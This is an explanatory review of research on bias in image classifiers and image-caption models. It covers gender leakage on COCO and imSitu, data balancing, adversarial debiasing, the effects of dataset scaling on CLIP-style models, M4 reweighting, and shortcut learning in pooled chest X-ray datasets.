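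3. Adjust for the classifier's mistakes. Random mistakes destroy information about gender, so an inaccurate classifier ought to leak less than the correct labels do. The researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the classifier, measured by F1 (a score that penalises both missed and false labels). An attacker using these spoiled labels was right 60.5% of the time.

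Bias amplification is the second figure minus the third, which is about 10 percentage points on COCO. The table shows the results after the researchers removed photographs until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
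| Training photographs of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| Leakage from correct labels | 67.72% | 53.15% | 68.26% | 53.99% |
| Leakage from spoiled labels | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Leakage from the model | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| F1 | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

Balancing discarded 73% of the photographs in COCO and 40% of those in imSitu. COCO lost more because removing a picture changes the count of every object in it. Afterwards, the labels were of very little use for predicting a person's gender, but bias amplification was slightly higher than before.

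I would not conclude from this that balancing did nothing.

On COCO, the attacker's advantage over random guessing fell by about a third, from 20 points to 13, although some of that drop may have occurred only because the classifier became much less accurate. On imSitu, it fell only from 27 points to 25. The size of the amplification is a little uncertain because the attackers received graded scores from the models but only yes-or-no labels from the data, and graded scores carry more information. This difference doesn't affect the comparison of a model before and after balancing.

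Balancing only the total numbers of men and women would have achieved even less. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses a version of imSitu that is 51.9% male overall, but within each activity the more common gender makes up 61.5% of the pictures on average.

### Cues that nobody labelled

Wang and colleagues think balancing failed because it accounted only for the labelled cues. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and many of the cooking pictures also include unlabelled children. The model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

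They didn't test this explanation directly, but one of their results fits it. When they blacked out a box around each person in COCO, an attacker could still correctly guess gender from the model's outputs 64% of the time.

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues looked for such cues systematically by training classifiers to predict gender from COCO pictures with most of the information removed. The table gives each classifier's AUC, where 0.5 again means random guessing.

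| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.93 |
| The scene, with the person's silhouette blanked out | 0.80 |
| A list of which of the 80 objects were present | 0.75 |
| The scene, with a box covering the person | 0.71 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.65 |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 0.58 |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 0.58 |

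Average colour probably predicts the gender label because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. People labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average, and people labelled male 13%. Results were similar when the researchers equalised the numbers of men and women. The cues also carried over to another collection, OpenImages, where a classifier trained on COCO images with the people covered up still scored 0.61.

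Removing the most gendered objects from the list wouldn't solve the problem either, because ten objects picked at random gave an AUC of 0.58. A developer would also have to balance poses, distances, colours and backgrounds, which most datasets don't record.

An object classifier may not use a cue that a gender classifier can find, and Meister and colleagues don't claim that it does. An AUC of 0.58 is also a weak signal. Their results show that proxies for gender remain after balancing, and the leakage results are the evidence that models learn some of them.

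### Training a model to hide gender

Since they couldn't balance cues without labels, Wang and colleagues tried to stop the classifier from using them. They attached a second network, called a critic, to the numbers that the classifier computes internally before it names anything. The critic learns to guess gender from those numbers, while the classifier learns to minimise

recognition loss − λ × critic's loss.

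The classifier is therefore trained both to name objects correctly and to make the critic fail, and λ sets the weight of the second goal. This method, called adversarial training, cut bias amplification from 9.9 points to 4.6 on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu. It lowered F1 by only 1.2 and 2.3 points, whereas balancing had lowered it by 11 and 6. Combining the two methods brought amplification down to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but F1 dropped to 39 on COCO and 30 on imSitu.

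Meister and colleagues object that this kind of method removes more of the scene than of the person. They repeated a version that masks parts of the picture itself, which shows what is removed, and found that 77% of the masked pixels were in the background. About a fifth of the background disappeared, including things the classifier might need to recognise. They argue that gender cues are so mixed with the content of these pictures that removing them all is largely infeasible.

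The 77% is less striking than it looks, because the background takes up most of a typical picture. If people fill 13% to 18% of it, masking pixels at random would take 82% to 87% of them from the background. The researchers also tested only the weaker version, which had reduced amplification only to 8.0 points on COCO. The version that works on internal numbers may well discard useful information about the scene too, but they didn't examine it.

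Later tests found a larger loss of accuracy. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) compared several remedies on COCO. It used a similar leakage measure, in which 0 means that the model reveals no more than the labels do, and measured accuracy by mean average precision, which summarises how well the model finds each kind of object.

| Training method | Leakage, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Leakage, ConvNeXt-B | Accuracy, ConvNeXt-B |
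|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 13.4 | 66.4 | 18.2 | 76.3 |
| Balanced by removing photographs | 12.2 | 58.3 | 18.2 | 66.3 |
| Balanced by repeating photographs | 9.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 73.5 |
| Adversarial training | 3.3 | 63.3 | 4.7 | 69.6 |
| People replaced with generated ones | 7.5 | 66.0 | 8.2 | 75.5 |

With ConvNeXt-B, the newer network, adversarial training cost almost seven points of accuracy. Removing photographs cost ten and didn't reduce leakage at all.

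The last row shows a remedy that changes the data. Hirota and colleagues erased the person from each photograph and had an image generator paint in a man in one copy and a woman in another. They made 30 versions for each gender and kept the one that best matched the prompt while preserving the original objects and colours. Everything outside the painted area, labelled or not, then appears equally often with men and women. This roughly halved leakage with very little loss of accuracy. With ConvNeXt-B, adding the generated pictures to the real ones worked less well than replacing the real ones, and leakage was 11.3.

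### Balanced labels in unbalanced combinations

Even the labelled cues can remain unbalanced by gender when they occur together. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but pictures with both labels show mostly women. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) explain in *Men Also Do Laundry* that the pictures tend to show men unloading packages outdoors and women unloading laundry or dishes indoors.

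The same thing can happen when each label is perfectly balanced, as in this constructed example:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading, outdoors | 40 | 10 |
| Indoors, doing something else | 40 | 10 |
| Unloading, indoors | 10 | 40 |

The label "unloading" appears in photographs of 50 men and 50 women, and so does "indoors", but 80% of the people unloading something indoors are women. Zhao and colleagues built a similar pattern into pictures of handwritten digits, using white corner pixels as the labels. One pair of labels occurred with one group 80% of the time in the training data and 92% of the time in the model's predictions. Measures that consider one label at a time did not detect this increase.

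They then tested existing remedies on real photographs, measuring how far the model's predictions shifted the gender share of each label combination. On COCO, a method that balances labels by removing photographs increased the average shift from 14.5 points to 17.2. On imSitu, the same method reduced it from 37.5 to 16.2. One possible reason is that their imSitu pictures have only two labels each, a verb and a location, whereas the 52 COCO objects they used can form 1,326 pairs and 22,100 triples, which are too many to balance.

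Zhao and colleagues call their measure multi-attribute bias amplification, which is somewhat misleading because it includes shifts towards equality as well as away from it. On a version of COCO with balanced single labels, the average shift was 21.9 points regardless of direction, but −16.3 when opposite shifts could cancel, so most of the movement was towards less skewed combinations. The researchers reply that these shifts can also do harm, for example if a model fails to recognise women typing.

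### Two shortcuts in one picture

COCO has too many cues for anyone to track how a model responds when one is removed. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, therefore built UrbanCars, a set of artificial images with two known shortcuts. The images contain no people, so the results apply to gender only by analogy.

Each picture has a car in the centre, and the task is to classify it as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. The researchers pasted the car onto an urban background (such as an alley) or a country one (such as a forest road) and put a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. *GRIT* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, reports that each type of car has 3,610 pictures where both match, 190 where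 only the background is mismatched, 190 where only the object is mismatched and 10 where both are. In the test set, all the combinations are equally common.

The table shows accuracy on the training mix and how it changes, in percentage points, when a cue doesn't match the car.

| Training data | Accuracy on the training mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
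| Balanced on object only | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced on background only | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced on both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing on the object removed that shortcut but made the model almost four times as dependent on the background. The method cuts every combination of car and object to the size of the smallest, which leaves 200 pictures of each, or 800 in total. The model probably relied more on the background because it still matched the car in 95% of those pictures, and there were only a tenth as many examples from which to learn what the cars look like. Balancing on both cues leaves only ten pictures of each of the eight combinations, which probably explains the drop in accuracy to 71%.

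Li and colleagues found similar trade-offs with several methods that don't discard data. Their own method trains separate final layers on pictures with different cues altered. It kept the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but it requires knowing what the shortcuts are.

### Why one group can lose while the worst-off group gains

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this trade-off with a simplified mathematical model. Each cue adds to a score when it matches the correct answer and subtracts from it when it doesn't, and the prediction is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car's shape counts for 1, the background for 2 and the object for 2. For a picture where only the object points to the wrong answer, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the model gets it right. If training removes the model's reliance on the background, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the model gets it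 wrong because the background no longer offsets the misleading object.

When both cues in a picture are wrong, the total rises from −3 to −1, and then to 1 once the model also ignores the object. Alavi proves that in this model, covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the model does worst), though it can harm other groups. In Li and colleagues' figures, accuracy on pictures with both cues wrong improved after either kind of balancing, which fits this pattern.

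Alavi also tested the prediction on bird photographs, where the shortcuts were the background and a watermark. Randomly replacing backgrounds during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. On UrbanCars, exact edits of both cues raised worst-group accuracy from 20% to 94%. Edits by an image generator raised it to only 72%, mainly because they often failed to change the cue.

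Data aimed at a known shortcut can work well. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a classifier that had learned to rely on a meaningless patch, so that adding the patch changed 33.5% of its predictions. Training on correctly labeled counterexamples that showed the patch on other objects reduced this to about 10%, and worked better than training on a matched set of examples without the patch. But fixing some shortcuts doesn't protect against the rest. When Alavi gave a model eight shortcuts and covered four, accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

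Language models show a similar pattern. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often increased others. They tried to reduce bias with edits and prompts instead of added data.

### Newer models on the same photographs

COCO may no longer reveal much about gender errors in newer models. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six models that take both pictures and text. When the models captioned COCO photographs, each model's rates of gender errors for men and women differed by less than two points, with captions that avoided gender counted as correct. The researchers then showed the models pictures of a worker with another person, such as a doctor with a patient, and checked whether they gave a higher probability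 to "his" or "her" for the worker. MiniCPM-o's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, and Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher for men. Both had gaps of about 0.1 points on COCO.

The researchers also tried to steer models without retraining them by putting a few example pictures with answers into the prompt. On pictures of a worker alone, MiniCPM-o's error rate was initially 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight examples that all showed women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men.

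## Image and caption models trained on billions of web pairs

People labelled the pictures in COCO and imSitu by hand, which limits how large such collections can grow. OpenAI's CLIP learned instead from 400 million pictures paired with the text that accompanied them on the web. Developers now use such models to search image collections and as components of programs that caption or generate pictures. If more data alone removed bias, the effect should be visible in these models.

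A CLIP-style model has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. The model scores how well they match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. During training it receives a batch of pairs, and for picture i the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ is a constant that the model also learns. The loss is low when a picture's own caption scores well above the other captions in the batch. (A second term does the same for each caption against all the pictures.) To classify a new picture, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a doctor", and takes the one with the highest score. Small differences matter here. With τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.25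 and 0.23 become probabilities of 88% and 12%.

This loss has no term for gender or race either, so the model learns about them only from which words appear next to pictures of which people. A developer can change those associations by gathering more pairs from the web or by selecting pairs so that groups and labels are balanced, and the two methods have quite different effects.

### Ten times as many pairs

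Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion image-caption pairs, about ten times as many as the largest dataset reported before. They also drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from this dataset. They trained SigLIP models, a variant of CLIP with a different loss, in three sizes. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so a model with only 1 billion pairs went through them a hundred times. This separates the effect of more distinct pairs from the effect of more training.

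| Measure | Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images matched to "male" over "female" (%) | Base | 83.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| | Large | 88.2 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| | Huge | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| Accuracy gap between income levels | Base | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| | Large | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| | Huge | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Accuracy gap between world regions | Base | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
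| | Large | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | Huge | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The first measure is a form of representation bias. It uses images from ImageNet, a general collection of objects and animals, for which an unbiased model would choose "male" about half the time. More data made no consistent difference to this bias. It also did not reduce association bias, which the researchers measured by showing faces to the largest model and asking it to choose between occupations such as "secretary" and "manager".

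This is unsurprising because a random tenth of a dataset has almost exactly the same share of men as the whole, and the same share of women among secretaries.

Gaps in accuracy narrowed, but less than the researchers' summary suggests. On photographs of everyday objects from around the world, the gap between regions shrank at all three model sizes. The gap between richer and poorer households shrank by 3.5 points for the smallest model, barely changed for the largest and grew slightly for the medium-sized one.

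The clearest gains were on subjects that are rare on the web. Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the pairs, which is 3.6 million in the 10-billion set and 36 million in the full one, and retrieval improved more in low-resource languages than in common languages. The large model's accuracy at identifying which country a household photograph came from, given a few examples, rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. By comparison, the largest model's error on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%. These are shortages of examples, like the missing photographs of dark skin, and more data is the right remedy.

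### From LAION-400M to LAION-2B

Outside researchers can't inspect Google's or OpenAI's collections, so most independent work uses LAION, a family of public datasets. OpenCLIP, an open-source project, has released the same model designs trained on LAION-400M (400 million pairs) and on LAION-2B (about 2.3 billion).

This is a less clean test of size, because the larger dataset, LAION-2B, was also filtered less strictly than the smaller one, LAION-400M. Their creators kept only pairs whose picture and text matched well enough according to an existing CLIP model, and they lowered the threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for LAION-2B. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech detector on 16 million of the captions. It flagged 0.298% of those from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-2B, a relative increase of at least 12% after allowing for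 sampling error. They suggest the looser threshold as one possible cause.

They then tested models on the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised photographs of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts. For each face, the model had to choose one of eight captions: "human being", "animal", the names of three apes, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues extended the test to 14 models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024). The table shows how often three model designs chose "criminal" for Black men.

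| Model design | Parameters | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99.5% | 79.6% |
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 14.0% | 77.4% |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the effect of more data depends on the size of the model. The smaller models improved with more data, but the larger one became much worse. For Latino men, the figure fell by 47 points with ViT-B-32 and rose by 69 with ViT-L-14.

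That may be true, but only one large design was available in both versions, and the contrast depends heavily on its low starting figure. On LAION-2B, the largest and smallest percentages in the table both come from designs with about 150 million parameters. The share of hateful captions also changed by less than one in 2,000, which looks too small to explain a jump from 14% to 77%. The test is unstable because seven of its eight captions are insulting, and a slight shift in similarity can move a whole group from one insult to another.

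Racial disparity can also grow even as a model calls fewer people criminals. With more training data, the share of white men that ViT-B-16 called criminals dropped from 62.6% to 26.9%. The original model was 1.4 times as likely to call a Black man a criminal as a white man, and the model with more data was 1.8 times as likely.

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) measured relative disparities of this kind. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.50. They conclude that training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M increased bias, but skew rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10, across two model sizes, two sets of photographs and six measures. The clearest rise was in racial skew for the "criminal" label, which increased in three of four comparisons and roughly doubled in two of them.

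Changing the source of the data had effects at least as large. With the large model and one set of faces, swapping OpenAI's 400 million pairs for LAION's 400 million raised gender skew for "criminal" from 0.23 to 2.18 and cut racial skew from 5.28 to 2.76. With the smaller model, the swap lowered gender skew. Only a few percent of faces received the label, which makes these ratios unstable, so individual figures deserve little weight. Still, the comparisons show that five times as much web data does not reliably remove such associations.

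### Who appears with which words

Until recently, nobody knew in detail who was in these pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic detectors to find people throughout the dataset and labelled almost 200 million of them by perceived gender and race or ethnicity. The race labels are rough. On a sample of 648 images, the classifier agreed with human annotators only moderately often, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

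The classifier labeled about 42% of the people as male and 35% as female, with the rest unclear or mixed. Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Relative to their share of the dataset, men were overrepresented in the matching pictures by 57%, Black people by 51% and people who looked Middle Eastern by 206%. White and East Asian people were both underrepresented by 22%.

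The researchers also tested whether such patterns in the training data predict what models learn. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", they compared the share of women in pictures captioned with that word with how strongly a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M associated the word with women. A linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test photographs. The figure was about 64% for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data. There were too few pictures of non-white people with each word to reach a conclusion about race.

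This is good evidence that gender associations in the data carry over to the model. The 60% to 70% figure describes how well the data predicts differences between words, so removing those associations would not necessarily remove that share of the bias. Measuring how much bias disappears requires changing the data and training a new model, as an experiment described below did.

### Accuracy when the cues mislead

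*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) reports tests of 194 public models, in which those with more training data coped better with misleading cues. "Scaling" in the title mainly refers to the size of the model rather than the amount of training data.

They used three tests. ImageNet measures ordinary accuracy. CelebA tests whether a model can tell if a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because few blond people in the dataset are men. UrbanCars is the set of artificial car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and a second object. For the last two tests, they recorded worst-group accuracy. The table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

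| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches the model divides a picture into | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Newer models tend to be larger and to have better data, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. On average, moving to a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely. In one series of four models trained on LAION-2B, worst-group accuracy from the smallest model to the largest was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%.

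The results for the car pictures suggest why larger models don't help. When the background and the object both matched the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52. When both were misleading, it was 0.16. Larger models apparently get better at using context, which helps only if the context is right. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy was about the same in both cases.

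The evidence that larger datasets reduce bias is weaker than the correlations suggest, because much of it comes from very small datasets. Models trained on 13 million pairs from CommonPool, a collection of unfiltered web pairs in several sizes, averaged 21% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group. The average rose to 41% with 128 million pairs and 62% with 1 billion, but was 61% with 12.8 billion. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the UrbanCars average only from 60.3% to 62.2%, and the CelebA average fell from 79% to 76%. These averages cover different mixtures of model designs. CommonPool's CelebA results did keep improving, from 53% at 1 billion pairs to 82% at 12.8 billion.

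Sarridis and colleagues put more emphasis on quality. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole 25-point gap to curation, which is probably too much. DFN-2B, which comes from a similar filter, averaged only 62.8%, so filtering alone may account for closer to 9 points. Other differences may explain the rest, since DFNDR-2B adds the outputs of other models to its examples, and the paper that introduced it also introduced a new family of models. Two other datasets of about a billion pairs, one filtered and one not, tied at 62.0%.

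It is still reasonable to believe that more and better data improves worst-group accuracy, even though there has been no progress on associations. In CelebA and UrbanCars, the picture contains the right answer, so a model that has learned what blond hair looks like can recognise it on a man and ignore the shortcut. A photograph of a face doesn't show whether the person is a secretary or a manager, so even a model with better vision, if it has to choose, can only fall back on what it has learned about men and women.

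Filtering can even strengthen associations. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly 131 CLIP models associated different groups with pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, while the number of pairs and the number of parameters did not. Models trained on filtered DFN data had the strongest associations, although DFN-5B came first on CelebA and second on UrbanCars in Sarridis and colleagues' comparison.

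The 26 tests behind this result include harmless ones, such as whether flowers are more pleasant than insects, so a model that learns every association more clearly would score as more biased. But Wang and colleagues also found that filtering improved results on standard Western tests and worsened them on cultural diversity and fairness. "Quality" in these filters usually means that the caption matches the picture, and every caption can match in a collection where nearly all the managers are men.

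### How M4 reweights the pairs

More data of the same kind leaves associations in place, so the obvious alternative is to change the mix of data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 models to test the effect of doing this with their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4).

1. Software labels each pair for perceived gender and occupation, using an image classifier for the picture and a word search for the caption.
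2. The developer chooses a target share for each group.
3. The algorithm gives each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, chosen to bring the data as close as possible to the targets.
4. It keeps each pair with probability q, so a pair with a weight of 0.7 has a 70% chance of staying in the dataset.

In step 3, the weights should satisfy two kinds of constraint:

|E[q(s − π)]| ≤ ε_R and |E[q(s − π)y]| ≤ ε_D.

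Here s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, π is the target share of women, y is 1 when the pair has a given occupation, and the ε's are small tolerances. Suppose every picture shows one person and π is ½. Each woman then contributes +½ times her weight to the average, and each man −½ times his. The first average is zero when women and men have equal total weight. The second is the same calculation restricted to one occupation, such as pilots, so it is zero when women and men in that occupation have equal total weight. Each occupation on the list has its own constraint of this kind.

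Many sets of weights could do this, and some would discard most of the data. M4 therefore minimises

½ E[u(q − η)²] + V × (total violation of the constraints),

where η is the fraction of the data to keep, u is the usefulness of an example and V sets how much a violation costs. The first term keeps all the weights close to η. To find the minimum, the algorithm goes through the examples and maintains a running penalty for each constraint, which grows while the constraint is violated. If there are too many male pilots, their weights fall and those of female pilots rise.

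M4 treats image labels and caption labels as separate attributes because merging them can hide an association. In the paper's example of eight image-caption pairs, the image classifier detects an occupation for two of the four people in a group and for none of the four outside it. If the occupation counts as present when either the image or the caption shows it, the rate is two out of four both inside and outside the group. The association then seems to disappear, but the image network would still learn from the images, where it remains.

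The researchers could keep 90% of their pairs, far more than in the earlier attempts to balance COCO and imSitu. Balancing reduced both representation and association bias. In a later test with SigLIP and 10 billion training examples, the researchers gave the model one photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which showed, for example, a nurse. Balancing cut the gap between the sexes for the most lopsided occupation from 38.8 points to 29.9 on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another and from 28.4 to 20.5 on photographs of everyday scenes.

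Those are reductions of 12% to 28%, in data where M4 was used to try to remove the direct links between gender and occupation. One might have expected larger reductions from Girrbach and colleagues' correlations. The two results come from different data and measures, but together they suggest that a model can rebuild much of an association from indirect links. Errors in the automatic labels may also have left some direct links in the data.

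Changing the training procedure can reduce bias further. When the task was to predict income from US census records, M4 cut the gap between the sexes in positive predictions from 18.6 points to 9.1. A method that builds the constraint into training cut it to 1.0, but made slightly more errors (16.4%, against 15.6% with M4).

### Proxies and competing constraints

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also balanced proxies to address indirect links between gender and occupation. They asked a language model for objects that might connect the two and got 42, including briefcases, tools, helmets and microscopes. They then added constraints so that each object would appear equally often with men and women.

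This reduced representation bias further, especially in models that had more training and used longer lists of numbers to represent each picture. The test helps to explain why. It compared the probabilities that the models gave to "man" and "woman" for ImageNet pictures, most of which show no people. A model that has learned to connect cars and tools with men will tend to give "man" the higher probability for a picture of a car. Balancing those objects removes the link that the test detects.

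Association bias, however, was worse with the proxies than without them, probably because the new constraints competed with the old ones. The following constructed set of 200 pictures shows how that can happen. It is already balanced by gender and by occupation, but not by headsets, which serve as the proxy.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with headsets | 20 | 0 |
| Pilots without headsets | 0 | 20 |
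| Other people, no headsets | 80 | 80 |

The next table shows what happens to the association bias for "pilot" and "headset" if the developer has to keep at least 180 pictures.

| Pictures to remove | Men and women left | Bias for "pilot" | Bias for "headset" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 male and 10 female pilots | 90 and 90 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 15 male and 5 female pilots | 85 and 95 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
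| 20 male pilots | 80 and 100 | 0.20 | 0 |
| All 40 pilots | 80 and 80 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last option removes both biases, but it keeps just 160 pictures, none of them of pilots. Within the limit, reducing the bias for headsets either increases the bias for pilots or leaves the repair incomplete. M4 penalizes violations, so it would produce some compromise. With 42 proxies, the other constraints can easily outweigh the few that concern occupations.

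This account may not be complete. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also write that they kept 90% of the data because that was the most they could keep while still satisfying the constraints, which leaves less room for a conflict. They also suggest in their appendix that balancing an incomplete list of proxies may strengthen the connection that runs through the missing ones.

Adding 20 pictures of female pilots with headsets and 20 of male pilots without them could resolve the conflict in the example. This would balance the dataset without discarding any data.

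### Balancing at the end of training

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a developer would rather fine-tune an existing one briefly on balanced data. To test this approach, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues split each model's training on a billion pairs into two stages. Some models received original data for the first 90% and balanced data for the last 10%. Others received the two kinds of data in the opposite order or with a different split.

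The last stage of training largely determined representation bias, even when it was only a tenth of the total. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that time came first or last. A short final stage on balanced data therefore fixes most of the representation bias but little of the association bias.

The researchers don't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is the number of relevant examples. Every picture of a person in the final stage can help to correct a general preference for "man" over "woman". The link between women and nursing is one of many separate links, though, and pictures other than the occasional one of a nurse do little to correct it.

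A model trained on balanced data regains most of its representation bias if its training ends with even a brief period on ordinary web pairs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

Balancing the data with M4 made the first models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. M4 had removed many pictures of people, because only those have a gender to balance, and detections of "adult" fell by about 25%. Few pictures in ImageNet, which tests classification, are about people, whereas about 40% of the pictures in COCO, which tests caption matching, have captions that mention them. Dropping pictures of people at random had the same effect. In the later SigLIP models, which used better-matched pairs, balancing slightly improved both kinds of task, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

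Repeating examples balances a dataset without discarding any, and it worked well for languages. In the 100-billion-pair study, seven low-resource languages together made up 0.8% of the data. Wang and colleagues repeated the pairs in these languages until each language made up 1%. Retrieval in those languages improved considerably, and accuracy in the common languages fell only slightly.

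## Chest X-rays pooled from two hospitals

A medical dataset often comes from a single hospital, and a model trained on it can do badly at other hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network to find diseases in X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 on other patients from the same hospital, but between 0.53 and 0.65 on patients from Stanford Hospital, not much better than guessing.

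Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of their comparisons, even though the test patients came from the same two hospitals as the training images.

### Four hospitals and 108 comparisons

The researchers used four public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (243,000 images after filtering), CheXpert from Stanford (192,000), ChestX-ray8 from the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (113,000), and PadChest (100,000). All four share nine yes-or-no labels (seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding"). For every label, the researchers trained the same kind of network on each collection alone and on each of the six pairs. They compared each network trained on a pair with the two networks trained on its individual collections, which makes 12 comparisons per label and 108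 in all.

Each comparison had four groups of test patients, those with and without the disease at each of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital's images lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group in 47 of the 108 comparisons. Some of the benefit of a second hospital comes from having more images, so the researchers also cut each pooled set to the size of the original one. Accuracy for the worst-performing group then fell in 51% of comparisons.

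### Edema at Stanford and at the NIH

Compton and colleagues blame the different disease rates at the hospitals. Edema (here, fluid in the lungs) appears in 26.01% of the CheXpert images and 2.11% of the NIH images. Pooling the two gives roughly these numbers:

| | Edema | No edema |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 49,900 | 142,100 |
| NIH | 2,400 | 110,600 |

About 95% of the images with edema come from CheXpert, so the hospital becomes a shortcut for predicting the disease.

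A network is unlikely to answer from the hospital alone. Answering "edema" for every CheXpert image and "no edema" for every NIH image would be wrong for 47% of the pool, whereas always answering "no edema" would be wrong for only 17%. The hospital matters in doubtful cases. Suppose an X-ray shows a faint haze that is ten times as common in patients with edema as in patients without it. Based on the hospital alone, the odds of edema are about 0.35 to 1 at CheXpert and 0.022 to 1 at the NIH. The haze multiplies these odds by ten, to 3.5 and 0.22, which are probabilities of 78% and 18%. A network that also recognises the hospital will therefore report edema in the CheXpert patient and no edema in the NIH patient, even though both X-rays show the same haze.

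Using the hospital to help predict disease reduces the total number of errors, as long as the disease rates stay the same. That may partly explain why Zech and colleagues (2018), whose study Compton and colleagues discuss, found that pooling data from two hospitals raised average accuracy. But the hospital rule gives the wrong answer for healthy CheXpert patients and sick NIH patients, so the model makes more of its errors on them.

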